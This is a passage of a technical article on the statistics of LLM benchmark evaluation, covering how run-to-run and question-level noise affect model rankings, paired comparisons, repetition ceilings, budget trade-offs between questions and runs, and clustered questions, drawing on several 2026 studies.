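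A bigger problem is that the reference ranking is computed from the same runs it is used to check. Suppose two models are equally good. With normally distributed noise, a single run will disagree with the combined ranking 30% of the time, an average of two runs will disagree 20% of the time, and an average of all three will never disagree, because it is the reference. If the reference came from three new runs instead, all of these rates would be 50%. The second run therefore appears to remove a third of the errors, although it gives no information about the models. With five independent pairs like this, about 84% of single-run rankings would contain at least one reversal, which is close to the observed share.

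The paper also describes the reference in two ways, as an average of the three runs and as a majority vote on each problem. These can rank models differently. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.6 averages 60% but scores 65% by majority vote, while a model that always solves the same 60% of the problems scores 60% either way.

The main text gives no counts of reversals in two-run rankings, so readers cannot check the figure of 83%. An estimate for one close pair suggests that a second run helps less than this. Grok-4 scored 79.7% and o3-mini 77.5%. If these are their true scores and both have a standard deviation of 1.8 points per run, a single run will put them in the wrong order about 19% of the time. Two runs reduce this to 11% and three to 7%. A second run is still worthwhile, but it removes less than half of the errors for this pair.

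The reported standard errors are harder to interpret. Averaged over models and conditions, they fell by 5% in total, from 0.0288 with one run to 0.0285 with two and 0.0273 with three. The authors say this roughly follows a 1/√R law, where R is the number of runs, but under that law the errors would have fallen by 42%, to 0.0166.

Question noise can explain most of the gap between the expected 42% fall in standard error and the reported 5%, because repetition reduces only run noise. If 68% of the variance comes from lasting differences between problems, three runs reduce the standard error to √(0.68 + 0.32/3) = 0.89 of its original value, a fall of 11%. But the size of the reported error doesn't fit this explanation. With question noise included, a score of 60% on 105 problems has a standard error of 4.8 points, well above the reported 2.9. Run noise alone would give about 2.7 points, close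 to the reported figure, but three runs should then produce the full 42% fall. The third run also reduced the reported error more than the second did, although the authors describe diminishing returns. These figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular number of runs.

When Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues compared other models with Grok-4, using three runs instead of one never changed whether a difference was statistically significant. But they reported odds ratios of 6 to 40 for most of these differences. If Grok-4 solves a problem 80% of the time, a model with one-sixth the odds solves it 40% of the time, and one run of 105 problems is enough to detect a gap that large. The test mostly left out close pairs, for which a second run might have changed the result. The paper also states that no confidence interval included zero difference, but its interval for o3-mini, which had an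 odds ratio of 0.79, ran from 0.53 to 1.17 and so included 1, the value that means no difference.

The team later gave its advice more cautiously in *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It recommends running a small pilot to find out how much results vary before choosing the number of runs. It says only that two runs worked in its own setup, and it suggests treating near-ties as "similar for now".

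### Stable rankings and near-ties

A fairer test compares single runs with a reference based on so many runs that any one of them hardly affects it. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of four 30-question mathematics tests and compared single-run rankings with the ranking from all 80 runs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. For rankings by plain accuracy, tau averaged between 0.76 and 0.81 on the separate tests. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.79 means that about 20 of the 190 pairs are reversed. Pooling the four tests into one of 120 questions raised tau to 0.865, or about 13 reversed pairs.

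Two runs would not have been enough to establish the full ranking on such tests, since the rankings in the earlier study by Hariri and colleagues took dozens of runs to stabilize.

The newer study also shows that a steadier ranking can be less accurate. Adding one greedy run per model as prior evidence reduced the variation in agreement between single-run rankings by 16% to 52%. Agreement with the 80-run ranking improved on three tests but fell on the hardest, and it fell from 0.865 to 0.786 when all four tests were pooled. Models rank somewhat differently under greedy decoding than under sampling, so the added runs shifted the rankings toward the greedy order.

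Other leaderboards have mostly kept their order when run again, usually because their models' scores were far apart. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a roleplay benchmark with 200 cases, ranked six models in the same order with each of three seeds. Neighboring models' averages differed by at least 2.6 points, while the standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.19 to 1.34 points. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) covers leaderboards where a judge model compares ten models' answers with those of a baseline. Over ten repetitions with Gemini as the judge, no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, but Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B, which were nearly tied, swapped places in four of the repetitions.

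Small tests leave more models too close to rank reliably. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, 49 of 280 combinations of model and task changed between pass and fail over five runs. The number of tasks a model passed had an average standard deviation of 0.94, and the authors conclude that their results cannot rank models only one or two passes apart. If the noise is large enough, even a wide gap can reverse. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an estimated effect changed from +23.3 to −9.3 points when the authors repeated the experiment.

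### From one run to fifty-six

How many runs a comparison needs therefore depends on the differences between the things compared as well as on the noise. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, measures both in a different setting, by counting the brands that chatbots name when asked for recommendations. The paper calls each pairing of a model with a prompt a cell, and uses a generalisability coefficient, G, to express how reliably the average of R runs distinguishes one cell from another:

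G = variance between cells / (variance between cells + run variance / R)

G ranges from 0 to 1, and with a single run it equals the intraclass correlation. To reach G = 0.80, a common target, the run variance divided by the number of runs must be at most a quarter of the variance between cells. The number of runs needed is therefore 4 × run variance / variance between cells, rounded up.

The table applies this rule to three sets of cells, with variances calculated on the logarithm of the brand count.

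| Cells compared | Variance between cells | Run variance | G with 5 runs | Runs for G = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 different questions, three models | 0.414 | 0.080 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Five wordings of one question, Gemini only | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.27 | 56 |
| The same five wordings, three models | 1.028 | 0.257 | 0.95 | 2 |

The run variance is almost the same for the 250 questions as for Gemini's five wordings, but the variance between cells is about 70 times smaller for the wordings. This raises the estimated number of runs needed from one to 56. That estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval starts at 19 runs and has no upper limit, because 35% of the resampled data sets showed no lasting difference between the wordings, and if the wordings are equivalent, no number of runs will separate them.

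Including two more models reduces the number of runs required to two, but it doesn't make Gemini's wordings easier to tell apart. The other models named almost no brands, so most of the variance is now between models. Similarly, a leaderboard with one very strong and one very weak model can have a high G even though chance still determines the order of the models in the middle.

The AI4Math study's advice to use two runs agrees with this rule. Its average intraclass correlation of 0.68 gives 4 × 0.32 / 0.68 = 1.9, or two runs. But that correlation is calculated across problems answered by one model, so two runs are enough to tell that model's hard problems from its easy ones. The number of runs needed to rank the models depends instead on the gaps between their scores.

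The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 5 to 7 for exploratory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The corrected version withdraws these numbers because the analysis code had replaced the study data with synthetic data. It now recommends a pilot of about ten runs, followed by the variance calculation. In a preregistered check on three data sets from other teams, estimates from the first ten runs were within 0.05 of the measured reliability in 37 of 39 cases. This supports the method well, although Żatuchin's company uses it in a commercial product and none of the outside data concerned brands.

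Enough runs for a reliable average may also be too few to detect a particular difference. In simulations of one model and one prompt under two conditions, Żatuchin defined a large difference as one where a random answer from the first condition is higher than one from the second 47 percentage points more often than it is lower. With five runs per condition, a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the results, detected such a difference 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

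With three runs per model, a two-sided rank test can never reach the 5% level. Six results can be divided between two models, three each, in 20 ways, so even if all three of one model's results beat all three of the other's, the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. An evaluator who keeps only three total scores per model therefore cannot show a difference at the 5% level with this test, however large the gap. The marks on individual questions contain much more information than the totals.

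### A threshold for two single runs

In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much results varied between runs before comparing any models. In their benchmark, models count objects in 1,586 images that contain misleading cues, such as a reflection or a printed number. They ran each of six models three times on every version of each question: a plain one, one with a hint and one that required further reasoning.

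If scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, single runs of two equally good models will differ by less than 1.96 × σ × √2 in 95% of comparisons. The authors therefore treat any gap below this threshold as no difference. With σ at 0.70 points, the threshold is 1.93 points.

The value of 0.70 comes from pooling all 18 combinations of model and question version. Across these combinations, the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points in the paper's text and from 0.07 to 2.52 in its table. Much of this variation could be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily fall between 0.16 and 1.9 times the true value. Pooling narrows that range to between 0.77 and 1.23 times the true value. It also prevents three scores that are similar by chance from being taken as a precise measurement. *Beyond Leaderboards* warns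 that zero spread over a few runs doesn't prove high precision.

Pooling across models can give a misleading threshold if some models are noisier than others. The next table instead pools the three standard deviations within each model and gives the threshold for comparing two runs with that much noise.

| Model | Average score, plain question (%) | Standard deviation per run (points) | Threshold for two single runs (points) |
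|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 28.2 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Kimi-k3 | 17.1 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

Kimi-k3 appears to be more than twice as noisy as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the common threshold of 1.93 points is too low for Kimi-k3 and too high for GPT-6 Astra. But with so few runs, six noise estimates could differ this much by chance. On the plain question, Kimi-k3's three scores had a standard deviation of 1.26 points, while independent answers averaging 17% would be expected to produce at most 0.94. Either the three scores were unusually far apart by chance, or something other than sampling changed between runs.

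Averaging three runs divides the threshold by √3, to about 1.1 points with the pooled σ. In Zhang and colleagues' results on the plain question, all models ranked next to each other differ by more than this, except Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, which are 0.1 points apart. The threshold accounts only for variation between runs, so it applies to the images tested and not to similar ones.

### What three runs would miss

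An average over many questions can be stable even if the answers to some of them are not. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) studied individual questions in *One Run Is Not Enough*. They asked GPT-4o each of 41 data science questions from university courses 100 times at a temperature of 1. They scored each answer on whether the model finished, whether the result was correct and whether the code ran, then calculated the standard deviation of the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

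Instability was 0 for easy data preparation questions, 0.66 for medium ones and 0.81 for hard ones. It reached 0.99 for medium questions about charts and 1.00 for hard questions about supervised learning, such as fitting a regression model. At that level, about half the runs succeed completely and half fail. Three runs would often show that the model is inconsistent on such a question, but are too few to estimate its success rate well. With a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 29 points after three runs, 16 after ten and 5 after 100.

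Rare failures are even harder to detect with only a few runs. On one regression question, GPT-4o gave correct numerical results in 92% of the runs. At that rate, three runs would all be correct 78% of the time and ten runs 43% of the time, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the model never fails. On a question that asked for a histogram, a few of the 100 runs added a box plot or produced a chart with odd gaps.

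The success rate also depended on which part of an answer Ni and colleagues checked. On a hypothesis-testing question, the model chose the correct test in every run but stated both hypotheses clearly in only 73% of them.

These results come from OpenAI models tested between March and June 2025, and the team does not claim that newer models are equally unstable. Their score counts an unfinished session as a failure, so some of the measured instability may come from the hosted service. Someone running a model locally could record crashes separately from wrong answers.

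Few evaluators need to run every question 100 times to rank models, because errors on different questions partly cancel out in the average. They may need that many runs if a single failure matters. If a model fails with probability f on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in R runs is (1 − f)^R. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible when no run has failed. That rate is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 3% after 100.

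## How much repetition can sharpen a comparison

Repeating a run reduces run noise but not question noise, so its benefit depends on how large each of them is. Two studies measured both kinds of noise, and their results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues calculated the benefit for one model's score. On a set of 99 programming problems, they found that even unlimited repetition would make the confidence interval around a typical model's score only 14% narrower. Wang calculated the benefit for the difference between two models that answered the same questions, and found that averaging many answers per question can halve the smallest difference an evaluator can detect, and sometimes reduce it much further.

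### The ceiling for one model's score

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Sixteen hosted models each wrote five Python solutions to each problem under each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal. The researchers set the temperature to 0.3 and top-p to 0.9 where the provider allowed. LeetCode's judge tested all 15,840 programs, and only accepted programs counted as correct.

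The variance of a score from R runs on N questions is (question variance + run variance / R) / N. With one run, both variances count in full. With unlimited runs, only the question variance remains. Dividing the first case by the second gives the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance:

ceiling = (question variance + run variance) / question variance = 1 + run variance / question variance

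N cancels out, so a longer benchmark with the same mix of difficulty has the same ceiling. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so repetition can narrow the interval by at most a fraction 1 − 1/√ceiling of its width.

Zhou and colleagues left out two models with inconsistent settings and found a median ceiling of 1.34 for the other fourteen, which gives the 14% narrowing. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ceiling, 1.71, so unlimited runs would narrow its interval by 23%. Qwen-Turbo had the lowest, 1.05, so its interval would narrow by only 2%. Five runs narrow the median model's interval by 11%, which is most of what is possible. The ceilings barely depended on the prompt, with a median of 1.29 for the minimal prompt. The ceilings of individual models are much less certain than the median. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash's ceiling runs from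 1.41 to 2.28.

The ceilings are low because, on average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none. Only the remaining fifth contributed to the estimated run variance.

### Why pooling the runs goes wrong in both directions

The ceiling equals 1 divided by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between questions. The median correlation here was 0.744. This correlation is also why the pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for these.

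Pooling treats the score on N questions, each run R times, as an average of N × R independent marks, with a variance of (question variance + run variance) / (N × R). If the score is meant to estimate performance on new questions like these, the correct variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation. With five runs and a correlation of 0.744, this factor is 3.98, so the interval should be 1.99 times as wide. Zhou and colleagues measured a median ratio of 2.05.

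For these exact questions, the variance should include only run variance / (N × R). The pooled variance is larger than this by a factor of 1 / (1 − intraclass correlation), or 3.9, which makes the interval 1.98 times too wide (the measured median was 1.96). The pooled interval is too narrow for new questions by about the same factor, but only because there were five runs. With ten runs, it would be 2.8 times too narrow for new questions, while its error for these questions would not change.

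### Twelve neighbours that five runs could not separate

Zhou and colleagues then ranked the sixteen models and tested each of the 15 neighbouring pairs. They drew 99 problems with replacement from the original ones, rescored every model on that set, and repeated this 2,000 times. At the 95% level, 12 of the 15 pairs remained unresolved. Even first place was uncertain, with Gemini 3.1 Pro leading in 57% of the redraws and o4-mini in 35%.

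The three pairs that the test separated have the widest gaps in the ranking, from 6.9 to 8.3 points. The widest gap it could not resolve was 5.5 points. Previous sections showed that neighbouring models can swap places when an evaluator repeats a run. Here the swaps come mostly from redrawing the problems, so it is unclear whether more runs would have separated any of the twelve pairs. The ceiling of 1.34 can't be used to settle this, because it applies to a single score, which has different noise from a comparison.

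### What pairing removes

The method for comparing two models comes from Miller, whose 2024 paper introduced the framework that both studies use. An evaluator who knows only two models' average scores has to add the variances of the two. An evaluator who also has the marks for each question can subtract one model's mark from the other's, question by question, and work with the differences. This is a paired comparison. The variance of the gap between the two models' scores is then:

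variance of the gap = (question variance of the differences + (run variance of A + run variance of B) / R) / N

question variance of the differences = question variance of A + question variance of B − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models' success probabilities rise and fall together across questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. If the two models have equal question variances and their success probabilities have a correlation of c, the second formula becomes 2 × question variance × (1 − c), which is zero when c is 1. Run noise does not cancel this way, because the random draws behind the two models' answers are independent.

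Miller illustrates this with a test of 198 questions on which both models' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the gap an evaluator would detect four times in five from 13.2 points to 7.5. The calculation mistakenly sets the variance of the difference between the two probabilities at 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 2 × 1/12 × 0.5 = 1/12. The corrected gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller calculated. The same mistake affects Miller's example of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap without run noise, which should be 727, not 969.

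### What Wang measured

Miller's examples use invented variances. Wang measured real ones by comparing every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. One example uses models that solve about half of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. The last column gives the smallest measured gap that is significant at the 5% level.

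| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the gap (points) | Significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the gap needed for significance to about 8 points. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes most of the question noise and averaging removes the run noise.

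In paired comparisons on MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from run noise. Question noise was even smaller relative to run noise when the comparison was between two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, it was about a sixth of run noise. When Wang averaged the results of five successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the measured difference between the two versions rose from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging five results can raise this figure by a factor of at most √5, to 3.8, so nearly all of the noise must have been run noise.

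Wang also offers a rule of thumb for paired comparisons with one run per model. If the models solve a share p of the questions, then:

variance of the differences ≈ p × (1 − p)

standard error of the gap ≈ √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Without pairing, the variance would be twice as large. On SWE-bench Verified, if two models each solve about half of the 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a gap between single runs needs to exceed 4.4 points, or two standard errors. Readers can apply this to published scores without per-question results.

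The rule follows from a simple statistical model in which two similarly capable language models have the same success probability, u, on each question. Wang assumes that u varies across questions according to a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. Each model's run variance is the average of u(1 − u) under this distribution, which is p(1 − p)/2, so the two run variances add up to p(1 − p). Because both models have the same u on each question, differences in difficulty cancel completely and all of the remaining noise is run noise.

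Real models fit the rule well on most of the benchmarks, but Wang plotted only pairs whose scores were within five standard errors of each other. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when the models do little better than guessing. Wang also found that Llama models running on vLLM varied less from answer to answer than other models, and suspected faulty settings. An evaluator who sees very little run noise on a local machine at a normal temperature should check that each repetition used a new seed.

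### Both results in one example

Suppose two models each answer 99 questions, with a question variance of 0.15 and a run variance of 0.05. Each model's ceiling is 1 + 0.05/0.15 = 1.33, almost exactly the median that Zhou and colleagues measured. Suppose also that their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9.

- Without pairing, one run of each model gives a variance of 2 × (0.15 + 0.05) / 99 and a standard error of 6.4 points.
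- Pairing reduces the question variance from 0.30 for the two models together to 2 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.03. The run variances still add up to 0.10, so the variance is 0.13 / 99 and the standard error is 3.6 points.
- Five runs reduce the run noise to 0.02. The variance is 0.05 / 99 and the standard error is 2.2 points.
- Unlimited runs leave only 0.03 / 99, for a standard error of 1.7 points.

| Standard error of the gap (points) | 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
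|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Paired | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Repetition reduces the unpaired standard error by only 13%, as Zhou and colleagues' ceiling implies, but it more than halves the paired standard error. Both rows use the same models and questions. Pairing removes nine tenths of the question noise, so most of the remaining noise is run noise. The ceiling for the paired comparison is 1 + 0.10/0.03 = 4.3.

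Expressing the other results as ceilings puts them on the same scale:

| What the evaluator estimates | Ceiling | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score, median in Zhou and colleagues | 1.34 | 14% |
| One model's score, U-shaped difficulty | 2 | 29% |
| One model's score, evenly spread difficulty | 3 | 42% |
| Gap between two models, worked example | 4.3 | 52% |
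| Gap between two models on MATH500, Wang | above 5 | over 55% |
| Gap between two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, Wang | about 37 | 84% |

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and some models appear to have agreed less than that on the LeetCode problems. Zhou and colleagues report how often the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in the three pairs they could separate. If the redrawn gaps are normally distributed, these rates imply standard errors of 3.3 to 3.6 points. After subtracting the run noise, the question variance of the differences is about 0.085 to 0.09 in each pair, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.8. The ceilings for these comparisons are therefore between 1.5 and 2.4, which is higher than the ceiling for any of these models alone but well below 4.3.

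A question variance of 0.09 on 99 problems leaves a standard error of 3 points however often the evaluator repeats the test, so a gap would still have to exceed about 5.9 points to be resolved. The widest unresolved gap was 5.5 points. If the other pairs are about as noisy, these estimates suggest that unlimited repetition would separate none of the twelve. The question variance might be lower for closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but those two were only 0.6 points apart.

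### How much comparisons differ

Repetition can sharpen some paired comparisons only a little. For a 2026 post on its engineering blog, the job-search company Indeed tested five small open models on the mathematics and biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Each model answered every question five times after reasoning step by step and five times directly. Indeed measured the difference in accuracy between the two ways of answering.

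The intraclass correlation of the differences determines how much repetition can help. With R runs, the width of the interval relative to a single run is:

relative width = √((1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation) / R)

| Model and subject | Gain from reasoning (points) | Intraclass correlation of the differences | Width with 5 runs, relative to 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, mathematics | +42.3 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
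| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | +26.7 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biology | −0.6 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | +7.6 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 8B, mathematics | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Five runs more than halved the width of the interval for Qwen 3 8B but hardly changed it for Gemma. Step-by-step reasoning let Gemma solve many questions that it otherwise consistently got wrong, but didn't affect its results on others. These lasting differences in how much reasoning helped on each question are question noise, and pairing cannot cancel them because the two conditions do not share them. Qwen 3 8B performed almost equally well with or without step-by-step reasoning, so most of the small differences in its scores were run noise.

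Repetition may not help even when the average scores are close. For Qwen 2.5 7B in biology, reasoning changed the overall score by less than a point, but the intraclass correlation of 0.58 indicates that it consistently helped on some questions and hurt on others. Part of any such effect may come from formatting. For example, the extraction rule could not find an answer in 31% of Llama's step-by-step biology responses, and these counted as wrong.

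All of these runs used temperature 0. The run noise came from the hosted service, which could send requests to different providers, so a locally run model would probably have produced less of it.

### Estimating the two parts from a pilot

An evaluator can find out which case applies by running both models a few times. The calculation starts by averaging each model's marks on each question and subtracting one average from the other. The variance of these differences across questions contains both the question variance and some leftover run noise:

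question variance of the differences = observed variance − (run variance of A + run variance of B) / R

Leaving out the subtraction can cause a large error. In the worked example, five runs would give an observed variance of 0.05, of which 0.02 is run noise, so the uncorrected estimate would be two thirds too high. Wang found a similar error of about 70% with five answers per question on MATH500. Adding questions did not reduce it, because the same bias affects every question.

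Small pilots give only rough estimates. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ceilings on the other half, the predictions were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. Since the median ceiling was 1.34, predictions this accurate are enough to show that repetition won't help much, but not to distinguish a ceiling of 1.2 from one of 1.4. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

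For the final interval, Indeed recommends redrawing whole questions with all of their runs attached. In its simulations with 200 questions and five runs, 95% intervals built this way contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also redrew the runs within each question, which counts some of the run noise twice. In their simulations this widened intervals by less than 5%, because run noise was a small part of the total. In Indeed's simulations, where nearly all of the noise was run noise, it made intervals 31% wider than necessary. Close paired comparisons resemble Indeed's simulations, so redrawing only the questions works better for them. With fewer than a few hundred questions, the small-sample problems described by Bowyer and colleagues also apply.

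A majority vote over the runs cannot replace the average here, because it measures the accuracy of the most common answer rather than that of a single answer. In Indeed's simulations with five runs, intervals based on the majority vote almost never contained the single-answer accuracy.

### When a steadier average misleads

Averaging measures how often a single answer is correct, which is not always what a model's user needs. Wang gives the example of one model that solves every question 60% of the time and another that solves every question 90% of the time. If the user takes a majority vote over many answers, both models will get every question right.

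The ranking of two models can reverse when the user can make repeated attempts and has a reliable way to check answers, such as a proof checker. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving any given question on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but with enough attempts A will solve every question while B will still solve only half.

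With enough runs, very small differences also become statistically significant. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. An evaluator cannot distinguish them from single runs but can with enough repetitions. The evaluator still has to decide whether a difference of one percentage point matters.

### How temperature and difficulty change the answer

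Zhou and colleagues caution that their ceilings apply to one benchmark at one temperature. They used a temperature of 0.3, while most studies that repeat runs use temperatures between 0.6 and 1. As Miller's true-or-false example showed, lowering the temperature can turn run variance into question variance.

Wang observed this exchange on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. In paired comparisons, run noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise hardly changed. Lowering the temperature therefore barely improves precision with one run and reduces it somewhat with many runs. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, run noise was still larger than question noise at 0.2.

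The mix of difficulty matters too, because only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong add to the run variance. These models solved most of the LeetCode problems either almost every time or almost never, which kept the ceiling low. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24, the run variance of 0.105 and the question variance of about 0.11 give a ceiling of 1.95, so repetition could narrow the interval around that model's score by at most 28%. The same benchmark can have a different ceiling for each model. As models improve and solve nearly all of a test's questions every time, repetition has little run noise left to remove.

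### Buying questions or buying runs

An evaluator with a limited budget can spend it on more questions or on more runs. If each question costs a fixed amount to obtain and each answer costs a fixed amount to generate, N questions with R runs cost:

total cost = N × (cost of a question + R × cost of an answer)

For a fixed budget, more runs therefore mean fewer questions. Substituting the affordable N into the variance of a score makes the variance proportional to:

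(question variance + run variance / R) × (cost of a question + R × cost of an answer)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on R. One is question variance × R × cost of an answer, which grows with R. The other is run variance × cost of a question / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs:

best R = √((run variance / question variance) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer))

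If questions cost nothing, the formula gives zero runs, so the evaluator should run each question once and use as many questions as possible. On the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues put the ratio of run variance to question variance at 0.28. Five runs are then the best choice if a new question costs about 88 times as much as an answer. They calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a question costs more than 3.5 times as much as an answer, because the formula then exceeds 1. But runs come in whole numbers, and comparing one run directly with two shows that the second is worthwhile only when a question costs more than about 7 times as much as an answer.

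In a paired comparison, repeated runs matter more relative to additional questions. The question and run variances now come from the paired formula, and each repetition requires two answers, one from each model. The table gives the results for the worked example.

| Cost of a question, in answers | Best number of runs for one model's score | Best number of runs for a paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
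| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 13 |

Even in a paired comparison, adding questions that are readily available reduces the standard error more than repeating runs. In the worked example, an evaluator who generates 495 answers per model could run 99 questions five times, for a standard error of 2.2 points. Running 495 different questions once would reduce it to 1.6. Wang's results therefore apply when the evaluator has already used every available question, which is common with small tests, or when new questions take a lot of work to check. They do not justify running a random tenth of a large benchmark ten times when the evaluator could run the whole benchmark once.

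R does not need to be exact. If questions cost ten times as much as assumed, the best number of runs is about 16, but using five makes the interval only 1.3% wider. If they cost a tenth as much, using five makes it 9% wider. Using too few runs therefore widens the interval less here than using too many, at least for a single model's score.

Other studies also favor using more questions, and suggest varying the wording before repeating the same prompt. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends at least three rephrasings of each question in a large data set, and using the rest of the budget for more questions. It advises against sampling several answers to each rephrasing, because run noise also averages out over many questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions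 accounted for about 80% of the variance of scores on MMLU. With a single prompt, the error stopped falling once the evaluator had used all the available questions. Dividing the budget between questions and different prompts roughly halved the error. However, a score from rephrased questions measures the model's performance over several wordings, not with the benchmark's official one.

### When only these questions matter

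When an evaluator runs every question in a fixed set, the choice of questions adds no noise to the score, but the evaluator still needs repetitions to know how precise the score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a plan to run 880 coding tasks five times each, with a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 answers. If a model always gives the same result on a task, one answer per task is enough to find the exact score. But one answer can't show that the other four would agree, so a valid interval has to allow for disagreement.

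Their solution is to run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then count how many of the 220 pairs disagree. If few do, the evaluator can conclude that the missing second answers would also mostly agree with the observed ones, and can report a narrower interval. The evaluator must choose which tasks to repeat before seeing any results, because the guarantee depends on that choice being random.

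Cheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In 15 of 16 model configurations, with 1,100 answers each, it gave narrower intervals on average than drawing answers at random from the full plan. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. Some of the reduction probably comes from covering every task, since a random draw misses some. The interval also describes only the 4,400 planned answers, not how the model would do on other tasks or even exactly how often it would succeed on these tasks in further runs.

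### Questions that come in groups

Buying more questions helps less when the new questions resemble the old ones. Miller's framework treats related questions, such as several about one passage, as a group. The standard error then comes from the group totals:

clustered variance of the score = sum over groups of (sum of deviations from the average score within the group)² / N²

If the marks within a group are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the usual variance. If they rise and fall together, the deviations add up before squaring and the variance grows. The formula also works for paired comparisons, using the differences between two models' marks instead of the marks themselves. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks. The last column gives the number of unrelated questions that would provide the same precision.

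| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error relative to the ordinary one | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

MGSM contains the same problems in several languages, so a model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail in the others. The factor that corrects the pooling error, 1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation, also applies to groups of questions if R is replaced by the number of questions per group.

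Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much grouping matters when the number of questions stays the same. The questions came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many variants of each by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with vLLM at a temperature of 0.6, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from.

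| 100 problems drawn as | Standard deviation of the score (points) | How often the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 | 51% |

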